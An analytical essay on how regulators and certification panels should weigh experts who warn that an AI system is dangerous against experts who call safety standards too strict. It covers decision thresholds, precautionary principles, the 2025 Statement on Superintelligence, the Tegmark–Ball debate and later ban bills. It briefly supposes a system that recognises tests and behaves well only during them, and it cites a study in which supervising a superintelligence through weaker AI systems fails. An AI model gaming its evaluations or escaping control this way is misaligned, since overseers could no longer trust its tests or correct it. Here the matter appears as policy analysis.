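# Weighing expert warnings about superintelligence against objections that safety certification is too strict

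## Two kinds of dissent and two kinds of mistake

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though authors and legislators draw the line in different places. Some proposals, including a public call in 2025, would forbid it until experts find it safe. A certification is a designated body's formal finding that a system is safe enough to build or release. The experts who sit on such a body or advise it will disagree. One may think that the body is about to approve something dangerous, while another thinks that it demands much more safety than the danger warrants. There is some reason to give the warning more weight than the complaint, because a catastrophe would be much worse than a delay. But this reasoning supports less than it seems to, and simple arithmetic shows where it fails.

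A hypothetical panel of nine experts is deciding whether to certify a developer's AI system that has passed the tests required by law. Seven members are ready to sign the certificate. The eighth says the system is dangerous because she thinks it recognised the tests and behaved well only while they lasted. The ninth says the tests are absurdly strict and kept a harmless, useful system from the public for two years. He wants the panel to loosen them before the next applicant.

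The eighth member's objection is pessimist dissent, an expert's claim that something others judge safe enough is dangerous. The ninth member's is optimist dissent, the claim that a refusal, or the standard behind it, is stricter than the danger warrants. The labels apply to objections, so the same person might be the pessimist about one system and the optimist about the next. The pessimist fears that the panel will wrongly permit a system that turns out to be catastrophic. The optimist fears that it will wrongly forbid a system that would have been safe and beneficial.

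The ninth member's complaint is ambiguous, and his colleagues can't answer it until he clarifies it. He may think harm is less probable than they believe. That is a claim about the system, and they should ask what he knows. Perhaps he has found a flaw in the experiment that alarmed them, or perhaps safe systems fail the test about as often as dangerous ones, in which case a failure would be very weak evidence of danger. But he may instead fully accept their probability and object to the standard, because he thinks they have exaggerated how bad the catastrophe would be or forgotten the people the system would have helped. More testing won't settle that disagreement, and an expert in machine learning has no special authority over it. The pessimist can be ambiguous in the same way, since "too dangerous" may mean that the harm is more likely than the panel thinks or that it is worse.

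### The permission threshold

Write p for the probability that the system would cause a catastrophe, L for the loss from wrongly permitting, and B for the loss from wrongly forbidding, which is the benefit that a safe system would have brought. A panel that permits loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. A panel that forbids loses B if the system would have been safe, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)B. The panel should therefore permit only if

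pL < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p < B / (B + L).

The fraction on the right is the permission threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which permission is still the better choice. It follows from the ordinary rule of picking the act with the best expected result, which the philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called the Bayes criterion. He noted that a choice between two acts requires only ratios of differences in value. The panel therefore has to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but doesn't need to assign an absolute value to a catastrophe.

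If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 1% if L is 99 times B and to 0.1% if L is 999 times B. The true ratio for superintelligence is hard to estimate, and 999 is just a convenient number for the arithmetic. The formula is also crude because it treats catastrophe as all or nothing, assumes that a refusal carries no danger of its own, and ignores the option of waiting for better evidence.

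In this example, the pessimist and the optimist are equally credible, meaning that either one's testimony should shift the panel's odds tenfold. The odds are p/(1 − p), so at probabilities this small, shifting the odds tenfold shifts p almost tenfold. The table shows the effect of each one's testimony alone, with the threshold at 0.1%.

| Panel's estimate beforehand | Decision without dissent | After the pessimist alone | After the optimist alone |
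|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | permit | 0.02%, permit | 0.0002%, permit |
| 0.02% | permit | 0.2%, **forbid** | 0.002%, permit |
| 0.5% | forbid | 4.8%, forbid | 0.05%, **permit** |
| 5% | forbid | 34%, forbid | 0.5%, forbid |

Only the pessimist changes the decision when the panel starts at 0.02%, and only the optimist does when it starts at 0.5%. Their evidential weight, meaning how far their testimony should move the panel's estimate, is the same in every row. Their practical effect, meaning whether the testimony changes what the panel does, depends on which side of the threshold the panel starts from and how far away it is. With these numbers, the pessimist can be decisive when the panel starts between roughly 0.01% and 0.1%, and the optimist when it starts between 0.1% and about 1%.

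A worse potential catastrophe lowers the threshold for refusal, so a panel's estimate of the risk will more often exceed it before anyone dissents. Such a panel is already heading for a refusal, so a further warning can't change its decision, and only an optimist's testimony could. People who argue from the stakes tend to miss that high stakes, though a reason to refuse more often, are no reason to stop listening to people who say that a refusal is mistaken.

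In the opening scene, both experts speak. If their evidence is independent, the two tenfold shifts cancel, so the panel returns to 0.02% and certifies. But suppose the panel hears only their final figures, 0.2% from the pessimist and 0.002% from the optimist, and takes the plain average. The result is 0.101%, just above the threshold, so the panel refuses. Averaging favours the pessimist, even though no member chose to, because with figures this small the larger one makes up almost all of the sum.

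Averaging can also hide how far apart experts are. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* (Elkin, 2021) gives the example of two equally reliable medical experts, one of whom gives a treatment a 0.3 chance of working and the other 0.9. Their average, 0.6, suggests that the evidence leans towards the treatment. Elkin recommends keeping both figures and mentions two rules for acting on them. The first compares options by their worst expected results. With L at 999 times B, permitting has an expected loss of about 2B on the pessimist's figure of 0.2%, while forbidding loses at most about B on anyone's figure, so the panel refuses, and the optimist's figure has almost no effect on the result. The second rule allows an act only if it comes out best on every expert's figures. Permitting is best on the optimist's figure and forbidding on the pessimist's, so neither qualifies and the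 panel needs some other way to decide. Two equally credible experts can thus lead a panel to certify, to refuse or to reach no verdict, depending on a choice of method that seems merely technical.

### Belief, threshold and burden of proof

Raising the panel's belief about p, lowering the threshold, or ruling against the developer whenever the evidence is inconclusive would each give the pessimist more weight, but each needs its own justification.

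The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this can be read as a rule about evidence, under which the same evidence yields a higher probability of harm than it would in other circumstances. Harris and Holm objected in 2002 that such a rule discounts evidence pointing one way but not the other, and that beliefs formed under it would drift away from the truth. Jonas may not have disagreed, since he expressly called his precept a practical one, according to *Nikil Mukerji, Adriano Mannino*, a review of a German book on the Covid-19 crisis. The book extends the idea to what people should believe when experts disagree.

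Peterson (2007), in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, rejects the precautionary principle as a rule for medical decisions but defends it as a guide to belief. He argues that decision makers should seek beliefs that are likely to protect people's health, and that it matters less whether those beliefs are likely to be true. He means this for regulators and doctors, not researchers. Others make a similar distinction, saying that scientists should be most concerned to avoid asserting a link that doesn't exist (a type I error) in ordinary research, and missing one that does (a type II error) in regulatory work.

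For a certification panel this seems unnecessary. As Elkin observes, Peterson's account deals with full beliefs, where a person either believes a claim or doesn't. Someone limited to full beliefs may have to lean towards the protective one because they have no other way to be cautious. A panel that can hold its estimate at 0.02% can instead be as protective as it likes by lowering the threshold. This leaves the estimate undistorted and usable for other purposes, such as deciding how much to spend on containment.

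There can still be good reasons to believe the pessimist more. She may have a better forecasting record, or she may have read logs that the optimist hasn't. But those reasons would apply equally if little were at stake, and high stakes don't make her more likely to be right.

Forgetting this leads to double counting. Suppose the panel's estimate is 0.002% and the threshold is 0.1%. A tenfold warning raises the estimate to 0.02%, which is still a fifth of the threshold, so permission stands. Then a member argues that the warning should count twice because the stakes are so high. The panel applies the tenfold shift again, arrives at 0.2%, and refuses. But the threshold already accounts for the stakes, which are the whole reason it is 0.1% and not 50%. Counting the warning twice has the same effect as treating L as 9,990 times B. A member who believes in that ratio should argue for it openly,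 so that the optimist can dispute it.

The philosopher Keith DeRose illustrates the difference with an example that Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, applies to lawmaking. A man driving past a crowded bank on a Friday decides to come back the next day, because he found it open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In a second version, a large cheque will bounce unless he deposits his pay in time. He is just as confident about the opening hours, but now he goes in to check. The risk of a bounced cheque raises the amount of evidence he needs, but it isn't evidence about when the bank opens. Juzaszek suggests that precaution can work on a lawmaker's beliefs in the same way, with the stakes determining only how much evidence is enough. He adds that stakes can sometimes lower the requirement, as when people give initial trust to someone who reports sexual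 violence. Believing a warning on thin evidence might be another case, but a panel with an explicit threshold has already made that allowance and shouldn't make it again.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It matters only when a panel has no estimate it is willing to act on, either because its members can't agree on one or because they can say only that p lies between 0.002% and 0.2%, a range that straddles the threshold. In that case, the system stays off the market if the developer bears the burden and goes ahead if the objectors do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the party with the burden usually has to meet a set standard of proof, and the argument should be about that standard. The encyclopedia therefore rejects as a misconception the common complaint that a developer with the burden would have to prove absolute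 safety, which nobody can do for anything.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much each dissenter has to show. When the developer bears it, the pessimist only has to leave the matter in doubt, while the optimist has to remove the doubt. The pessimist will therefore prevail more often, even if the two are equally credible and face the same threshold. There is a decent argument for this arrangement that has little to do with who is right. A developer who must show safety has a reason to run the tests, whereas a developer whose product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to look for problems. That is a reason to make developers produce evidence, but not a reason for a panel to discount an optimist who has produced some.

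### Rudner and Jeffrey on the cost of error

Philosophers of science debated a closely related problem in the 1950s, now called inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953) gave the classic statement of it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that because no hypothesis is ever completely verified, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as scientists, not merely as citizens or parents.

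Jeffrey thought this got the scientist's job wrong. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be good enough for a veterinarian treating a monkey but too weak for a physician treating a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim once and for all will give one of them the wrong answer. Adopting the strictest standard anyone could want doesn't help, since it would be too strict for every less demanding use. So the scientist should report a probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide, according to what they stand to lose.

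Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he conceded that the objection was among the strongest against his view, that his view presupposed a satisfactory theory of probability, and that it would be hard to put into practice.

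A certification panel can use both Rudner's view and Jeffrey's. Like the physician, the panel must choose one act for one system. It has to decide how much evidence is enough, and it should base that decision on how bad each of the two mistakes would be, much as Rudner says. The experts who testify don't have to make that choice, so Jeffrey's advice is better for them. Suppose the pessimist privately puts the danger at 0.02% and tells the panel, "I cannot call this system safe." She has already applied her own view of the stakes. If the panel takes her statement as evidence of great danger and then applies its own low threshold, it counts the stakes twice without noticing. An optimist who says "this is safe" may likewise have included a private opinion about the value of the technology. The panel can expose most of these hidden judgments by asking both experts for a number and the reasons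 behind it.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who took up Rudner's argument, used the example of toxicologists studying dioxin, who must choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level means fewer false alarms, which bring needless regulation, but more missed cancers. The toxicologists make that choice before any figure reaches a regulator. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that advisers have deep practical reasons to make such judgments. By contrast, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, contend that social values should play no part in setting standards of scientific evidence. People disagree about values in ways that evidence can't resolve, they argue, so bringing values in would close scientific debates too early and weaken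 the conclusions. They distinguish when evidence suffices for science from when it suffices for action.

Separating estimates of risk from judgments about the stakes is a sensible ideal for testimony. It is harder to achieve for a new kind of AI system than for a vaccine batch, where an inspector can sample the vials. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% has had to decide whether an odd result was noise or a sign of a real problem, and her sense of what is at stake may have influenced that decision. A panel can ask her about that influence, but it probably can't get an estimate entirely free of it.

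### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. People often cite it as though it settled the dispute, but *Precautions & nature*, an essay critical of the principle, counts at least twenty definitions, which range from weak to strong and are not all compatible.

The standard example of a weak precautionary principle is the 1992 Rio Declaration. It says that where damage would be serious or irreversible, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one bad argument for inaction but still lets costs determine the threshold for action. The usual strong example is the statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread. It says that precautionary measures should follow when an activity raises threats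 of harm, even if science hasn't fully established the causes, and that the proponent of the activity "should bear the burden of proof". Unlike the Rio text, it doesn't mention cost-effectiveness. A rule that keeps superintelligence illegal until experts certify it resembles the Wingspread version, because doubt counts against the developer.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarises the critics' dilemma as the charge that the principle is either vacuous or irrational. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known proponent of this objection, calls the weak form trivial because everybody already accepts that action needn't wait for absolute proof. He takes the strong form to require regulation whenever there is any possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Because regulating has risks too, he argues, such a rule would forbid both acting and not acting. Defenders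 reply that hardly anyone proposes a principle that applies to every trifling risk, and that the dangers of acting and of holding back are seldom equal. They also deny that the weak form is empty, since regulators have often cited missing proof as a reason to do nothing. These replies keep the principle from forbidding every option, but they make it depend on how the two dangers compare in each case, and optimists' arguments about that comparison deserve a hearing.

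One version of the precautionary principle, which Peterson formulated in 2003, rules out any option that has a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Applied to certification, it would permit a system only if the probability of such an outcome were zero. No evidence short of certainty could then overturn a refusal, however credible the expert who offered it.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more careful version in 2006, asking when it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey had thought that such extreme caution must sometimes be right, but could not say when. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner accepts the rule only when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the feared outcomes are realistic, the options the rule rejects could end unacceptably, and the people deciding care relatively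 little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees. A pessimist about superintelligence could plausibly claim the first three. An optimist would most naturally dispute the fourth, because he thinks the gains would be enormous and people would care about them very much.

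## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and who must prove what

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Such a ban gives experts who warn of danger an advantage, because they can keep it in place by continuing to disagree. The size of this advantage depends on details that the Statement leaves open.

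### The Statement on Superintelligence

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mixture of signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Members of the public could also sign, and the Statement had 32,214 signatures when the blogger thezvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The signatures therefore show wide support for a ban, but they don't measure scientific opinion.

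The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to count everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, which somewhat overstates the poll's result.

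Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin's announcement uses "most". A system that beat everyone at science and law but was poor at persuasion might meet the announcement's definition but not the preamble's.

The consensus condition is even vaguer. The relevant scientists might be the few thousand people who build the most capable models, everyone who publishes on machine learning, or a wider group that includes security experts. There is no threshold for "broad", and nobody is responsible for declaring that a consensus exists. People who object to lifting the ban needn't give reasons, and there is no body to hear complaints that the ban is too strict.

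The consensus must also be that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it can be. Scientists could all accept that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. The two conditions are only a minimum, so a government could keep the ban after both were met without contradicting the Statement.

Tegmark has said the vagueness was deliberate. In an exchange that thezvi reports, he pointed out that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander similarly defended general statements of intent as a way for people to discover that others share their concern before working out a policy. This is a reasonable defence of a petition, but anyone who wants to turn it into law still has to decide what to do about dissenting experts.

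### What a developer would have to show

Later that year, Tegmark debated the Statement with Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira hosted the debate on his podcast *Doom Debates*, in the episode *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball started with the difficulty of defining superintelligence. He imagined a system that has solved the open problems of mathematics and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark, but a law against superintelligence might well forbid it. He thought that in practice legislators would allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too scary.

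Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. If credible experts think a system could cause serious harm, its developer should have to show that it won't. The developer would quantify the harms and benefits, and independent experts with no financial interest would decide whether the system was worth having. He said that society already treats medicines this way, and that a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

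Tegmark's scheme is quite different from the Statement, and it doesn't need a consensus of the whole field. A warning from credible experts triggers the process, so pessimist dissent has a practical effect at the start that optimist dissent lacks. But the panel then weighs harms against benefits, and an expert who thinks the standard is too strict can make that case. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself.

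Ball also objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive claims about a plane's parts, such as that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the government should set the overall target, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let companies work out how to meet it.

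Tegmark's answer meets the logical objection, because "The chance of failure is below 0.1%" is a positive claim that evidence can support. Thezvi, who signed the Statement, likewise doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and asks only for an acceptable level of risk. But Ball's practical objection still holds. A system with failure rate r passes n independent tests with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so a panel that wants 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Aeroplanes can build up such a record in service because the world survives their crashes. A superintelligence can't safely build up its record that way, and if it behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3,000 passed tests could be very weak evidence that it is safe.

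Ball also worried about politics, because AI will threaten the jobs and profits of many established groups and he expected them to use any approval process as a "cudgel" against technology that does more good than harm. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court votes on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support that law, but its results wouldn't worry him much, because he expected all nine justices to find that a model like his GPT-7 wasn't likely to do so. But if union representatives were on the panel and were asked whether the model might be dangerous or eliminate jobs, they might block it.

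Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said the signatories had very different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared a loss of control. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders feared that workers would become dependent on handouts, and some religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. Tegmark would be very happy to begin with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government.

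The two men were fairly close on that narrow question, which is also the kind on which a warning is easiest to interpret. An expert who votes against a system because it might cause unemployment isn't offering evidence that it will escape control, and a panel that counts her vote as such evidence will overestimate the danger. The Statement's requirement of public buy-in makes this confusion harder to avoid, because the public can withhold its support for any reason.

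### When one mistake is too many

Ball described how the United States usually regulates a technology. Companies build it, people use it, some of them get hurt, and courts make the companies pay. Lessons from that experience gradually become technical standards and eventually law. He argued that officials who write standards before anyone has that experience tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome ones.

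Tegmark accepted that this had worked for fire and cars, but thought it stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, which is why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs and face lawsuits only if something goes wrong. When Ball said that a company would be liable for deaths caused by its AI, Tegmark asked whom it would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball conceded that liability is useless in that case and weak against any disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A pandemic might do $100 trillion of damage, and suing OpenAI would recover only a small part of it.

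But Ball preferred controls at the points where an AI system needs something from the physical world, rather than government licensing of models. For instance, firms that make DNA to order can screen the orders for pathogens. He also said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen.

Tegmark's argument is stronger on timing. If the feared harm would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, the check has to come first. This justifies having a standard before release, but it is little help in deciding how strict the standard should be, and no help to a panel deciding how many objections should block a system. Someone can agree that even one such mistake is too many and still think the system under review is very unlikely to cause it.

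Ball argued that people who propose a regime requiring permission in advance must also prove that it is worth having, because every such regime has major drawbacks. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he said still tests drugs for their average effect on large populations although many diseases differ from patient to patient. In his view, the regime had locked in an old assumption, and the people who run the trials now have an interest in keeping it. Tegmark asked whether Ball would shut the FDA down. Ball said he wanted deep reform but did think drugs need testing before people take them.

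Ball's and Tegmark's burdens of proof are compatible. People who want a licensing law have to persuade a legislature that its benefits exceed its costs, and once the law exists, developers have to persuade the licensing body. Ball's example also gives a certification panel a good reason to listen to optimists. If an assumption behind a standard is no longer true, the panel will probably learn this from someone who complains that the standard is too strict.

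### Their probabilities of doom

Shapira asked both men for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in a catastrophe on the scale of extinction if governments add no further regulation. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said that without anything like an FDA for AI, the chance of losing control was definitely over 90%. He cited a paper he had written with three students about a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which humans supervise it through a chain of weaker AI systems. In their most optimistic scenario, the proposal failed 92% of the time.

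Under the permission threshold from the previous section, a panel that accepted Ball's estimate would refuse only if a catastrophe were more than 9,999 times as bad as losing the benefits of a safe system, while a panel that accepted Tegmark's would permit only if the benefits were more than nine times as large as the loss from a catastrophe. But both men were forecasting what would happen to the world under a policy of doing nothing more, not estimating the danger of a particular system before a panel, and Tegmark's figure doesn't apply if governments regulate.

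The figures are also less reliable than they sound. Tegmark's 92% concerns one method of control, though he invited people with better methods to publish them. Ball soon abandoned his number. In the introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate, host Nathan Labenz reports that Ball later wrote on Twitter that he had made it up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Shapira had meanwhile misquoted the number as 0.1%, ten times too high. Because 0.1% was exactly the threshold for the nine-member panel, this error alone would turn a clear case for permission into an evenly balanced one.

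Because of Ball's retraction, a panel shouldn't put 0.01% into a formula and treat the result as his considered opinion. The retraction doesn't make him a pessimist, though, since he also called the probability "very low" and gave reasons.

Shapira thought the gap between the two men's probabilities explained the whole dispute. He predicted that if both moved to around 25% or 40%, their policies would become very similar. I doubt the transcript supports this.

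Ball's own nightmare was a tyranny in which a small group controls the most powerful systems and most people have very little say, and he thought licensing could make it substantially more likely. Someone with that fear could greatly raise his estimate of doom and still oppose a licence. Labenz, by contrast, signed the Statement and can't get his own estimate of doom below 1%, yet he dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI and would accept it only if nothing better were available.

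### Whether the consensus condition amounts to a permanent ban

Ball told supporters of the Statement that he would have stayed silent if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the "until proven safe" part. He argued that to find out whether a superintelligence is safe, researchers must build at least large parts of it and study them in a confined setting, which the ban would forbid. If the government exempted an approved group, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

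Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed that the authors included the clause as a concession to people like Ball. A commenter on thezvi's post instead called the clause's two conditions an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever", and asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met them.

Russell, quoted by Hardin, answers such complaints by saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say could cause extinction. Thezvi adds that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the ban would hardly affect anyone in that time.

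The comparison with fire and phones isn't very strong, because nobody made those technologies wait for a consensus. Medicines and aircraft do need approval, and many get it, but regulators judge each product on evidence about that product and don't require a whole scientific field to agree first. Ball's point about research is harder to answer. A licence for confined experiments would let the research continue, but it would also create the privileged group he fears.

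### Fifty experts and the veto

Whether a consensus rule works as a permanent ban depends partly on how many objections it allows. Suppose 50 experts examine a safe system, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly calling it dangerous. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a unanimity rule would block the system about 92% of the time. A rule that allows up to five objections would block it only about 4% of the time.

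Now suppose the system is dangerous and each expert has a 30% chance of spotting the danger. The probability that all 50 miss it is 0.7⁵⁰, or roughly one in 56 million. The probability that five or fewer spot it is 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. Tolerating five objectors thus removes most wrongful refusals but adds a small chance of permitting a catastrophe.

Which rule is better depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing a safe system. If it would be 999 times as bad, the tolerant rule has the lower expected loss unless the system had more than about a 55% chance of being dangerous before the experts examined it. If it would be a million times as bad, requiring unanimity has the lower expected loss whenever that initial chance is above roughly 0.12%.

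With the same numbers, a panel of 50 experts will raise 2.5 objections on average to a safe system and 15 to a dangerous one. Each objection is six times as likely if the system is dangerous (30% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by six. Each expert who doesn't object multiplies them by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. Five objectors and 45 others together divide the odds by about 120. Five objections are therefore good evidence that the system is safe, because a dangerous one would almost certainly have produced more. The odds of danger rise only if at least eight experts object. A panel that starts with a 1% probability of danger and has a permission threshold of 0.1% should certify with up to six objectors and refuse with seven or more.

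This assumes that all 50 are equally good and that the panel knows only how they voted. If one objector has read logs that the other 49 haven't seen, the panel should look at the logs before it counts the votes.

Who counts as an expert also matters. With the same 5% error rate, requiring unanimity among ten experts would block a safe system 40% of the time, and requiring it among 200 would almost always block one. So if "broad" means nearly everyone, a more inclusive definition of "scientist" makes the ban harder to lift, even if the additional scientists are just as reliable. A rule that lets a fixed percentage of experts object doesn't have this problem. On the most natural reading, the "broad" consensus the Statement asks for need not be unanimous, so it is unfair to say that the Statement gives every scientist a veto.

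The least realistic assumption is that the experts judge independently, because AI researchers read the same papers and often rely on the same tests. If all 50 always shared one opinion, they would be no better than a single expert. Under either rule, they would wrongly refuse a safe system 5% of the time and miss a dangerous one 70% of the time. The table also shows a milder case, in which all 50 share one opinion a fifth of the time and otherwise judge independently.

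| Rule | Safe system refused, independent experts | Dangerous system permitted, independent experts | Safe system refused, one-in-five chance of a shared opinion | Dangerous system permitted, one-in-five chance of a shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objectors allowed | 92% | about 1 in 56 million | 75% | 14% |
| Up to five objectors allowed | 4% | 0.07% | 4% | 14% |

If the experts have a modest chance of sharing a blind spot, the risk of missing the danger rises to 14% under both rules. Requiring unanimity still rejects many more safe systems, but it now adds almost no protection. The panel would gain more from finding experts who use different methods than from requiring all the existing ones to agree.

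Shared opinions can also cause permanent refusal. If six of the 50 experts believe that no superintelligence could ever be safe, they will object to every system, and the panel will always refuse, even under the rule that tolerates five objectors. Their votes carry no information about any particular system, because they would vote the same way on a safe one and a dangerous one. Likewise, six experts who would approve anything make a panel look more confident than its evidence warrants. The panel can't simply exclude the six objectors, since they might be right about superintelligence in general. But it should judge their shared argument once, on its merits, rather than count it as six new warnings about each system.

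### Later proposals

Since the Statement, campaigners and legislators have written more detailed bans. The one closest to the Statement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents this proposal as one way to put the Statement into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training any AI system using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, tracks AI chips, and restricts research that would make AI more capable. The halt could last for decades.

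Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate but suggest several. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Other possible conditions are an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence and strong controls on misuse. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must be long because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, so they say governments should prepare for a long halt that they can shorten later.

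The suggested conditions face the problem Ball raised about research. Scher and colleagues expect the much harder alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. But the agreement would prevent anyone from building those systems, so the record of success would come from weaker ones. A pessimist could then argue, without contradiction, that even a perfect record doesn't cover the very advanced systems that matter. The draft text does allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, which would help with part of the problem.

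The draft also makes it easier to act on a warning than on a complaint that a limit is too strict. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council, which could act only if they agreed, so either could block a relaxation. But the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately for thirty days if inaction would pose a security risk. The draft has no similar emergency route for someone who shows that a limit is needlessly strict, although the parties would hold a review conference every three years. The commentary on the draft acknowledges that overzealous officials might impose restrictions with little or no benefit.

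The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 drops the idea of a test for lifting the ban. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy their systems. A board of AI experts would advise the department, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Expert opinion could therefore help a developer of other advanced AI, but only another act of Congress could make superintelligence legal.

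Sanders had taken a different approach in March, when he introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Congress would decide when the moratorium ends, and scientists would have no formal part in the decision.

A permanent ban shifts the disagreement among experts to what counts as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across *most* domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.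 Ball's harmless mathematician and lawyer might well be illegal under the broader wording. Proving it safe wouldn't help its developer, who would have to argue that it matches human performance in too few domains to count as superintelligence.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 that defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or neutralise the human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would also restrict the "precursors" from which someone could develop such a system. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti rejects a mere slowdown, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence later would not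 reduce the threat.

Sobel, like Tegmark, defines what is forbidden by its harm, but Tegmark would let a developer show that a system won't cause the harm, whereas Sobel's definition covers any system that *could*. A system able to overpower a government would seem to remain illegal even if every expert believed it never would. Optimists could still win by showing that the system lacks this ability, and pessimists would have to argue only about its abilities, without predicting its behaviour.

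| Proposal | Length of the ban | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | until both conditions hold | broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | unspecified |
| Tegmark's licensing scheme | no general ban | a developer's evidence about harms and benefits | independent experts |
| MIRI's draft agreement | possibly decades | conditions still open, perhaps including a consensus on alignment methods | the United States and China, at first |
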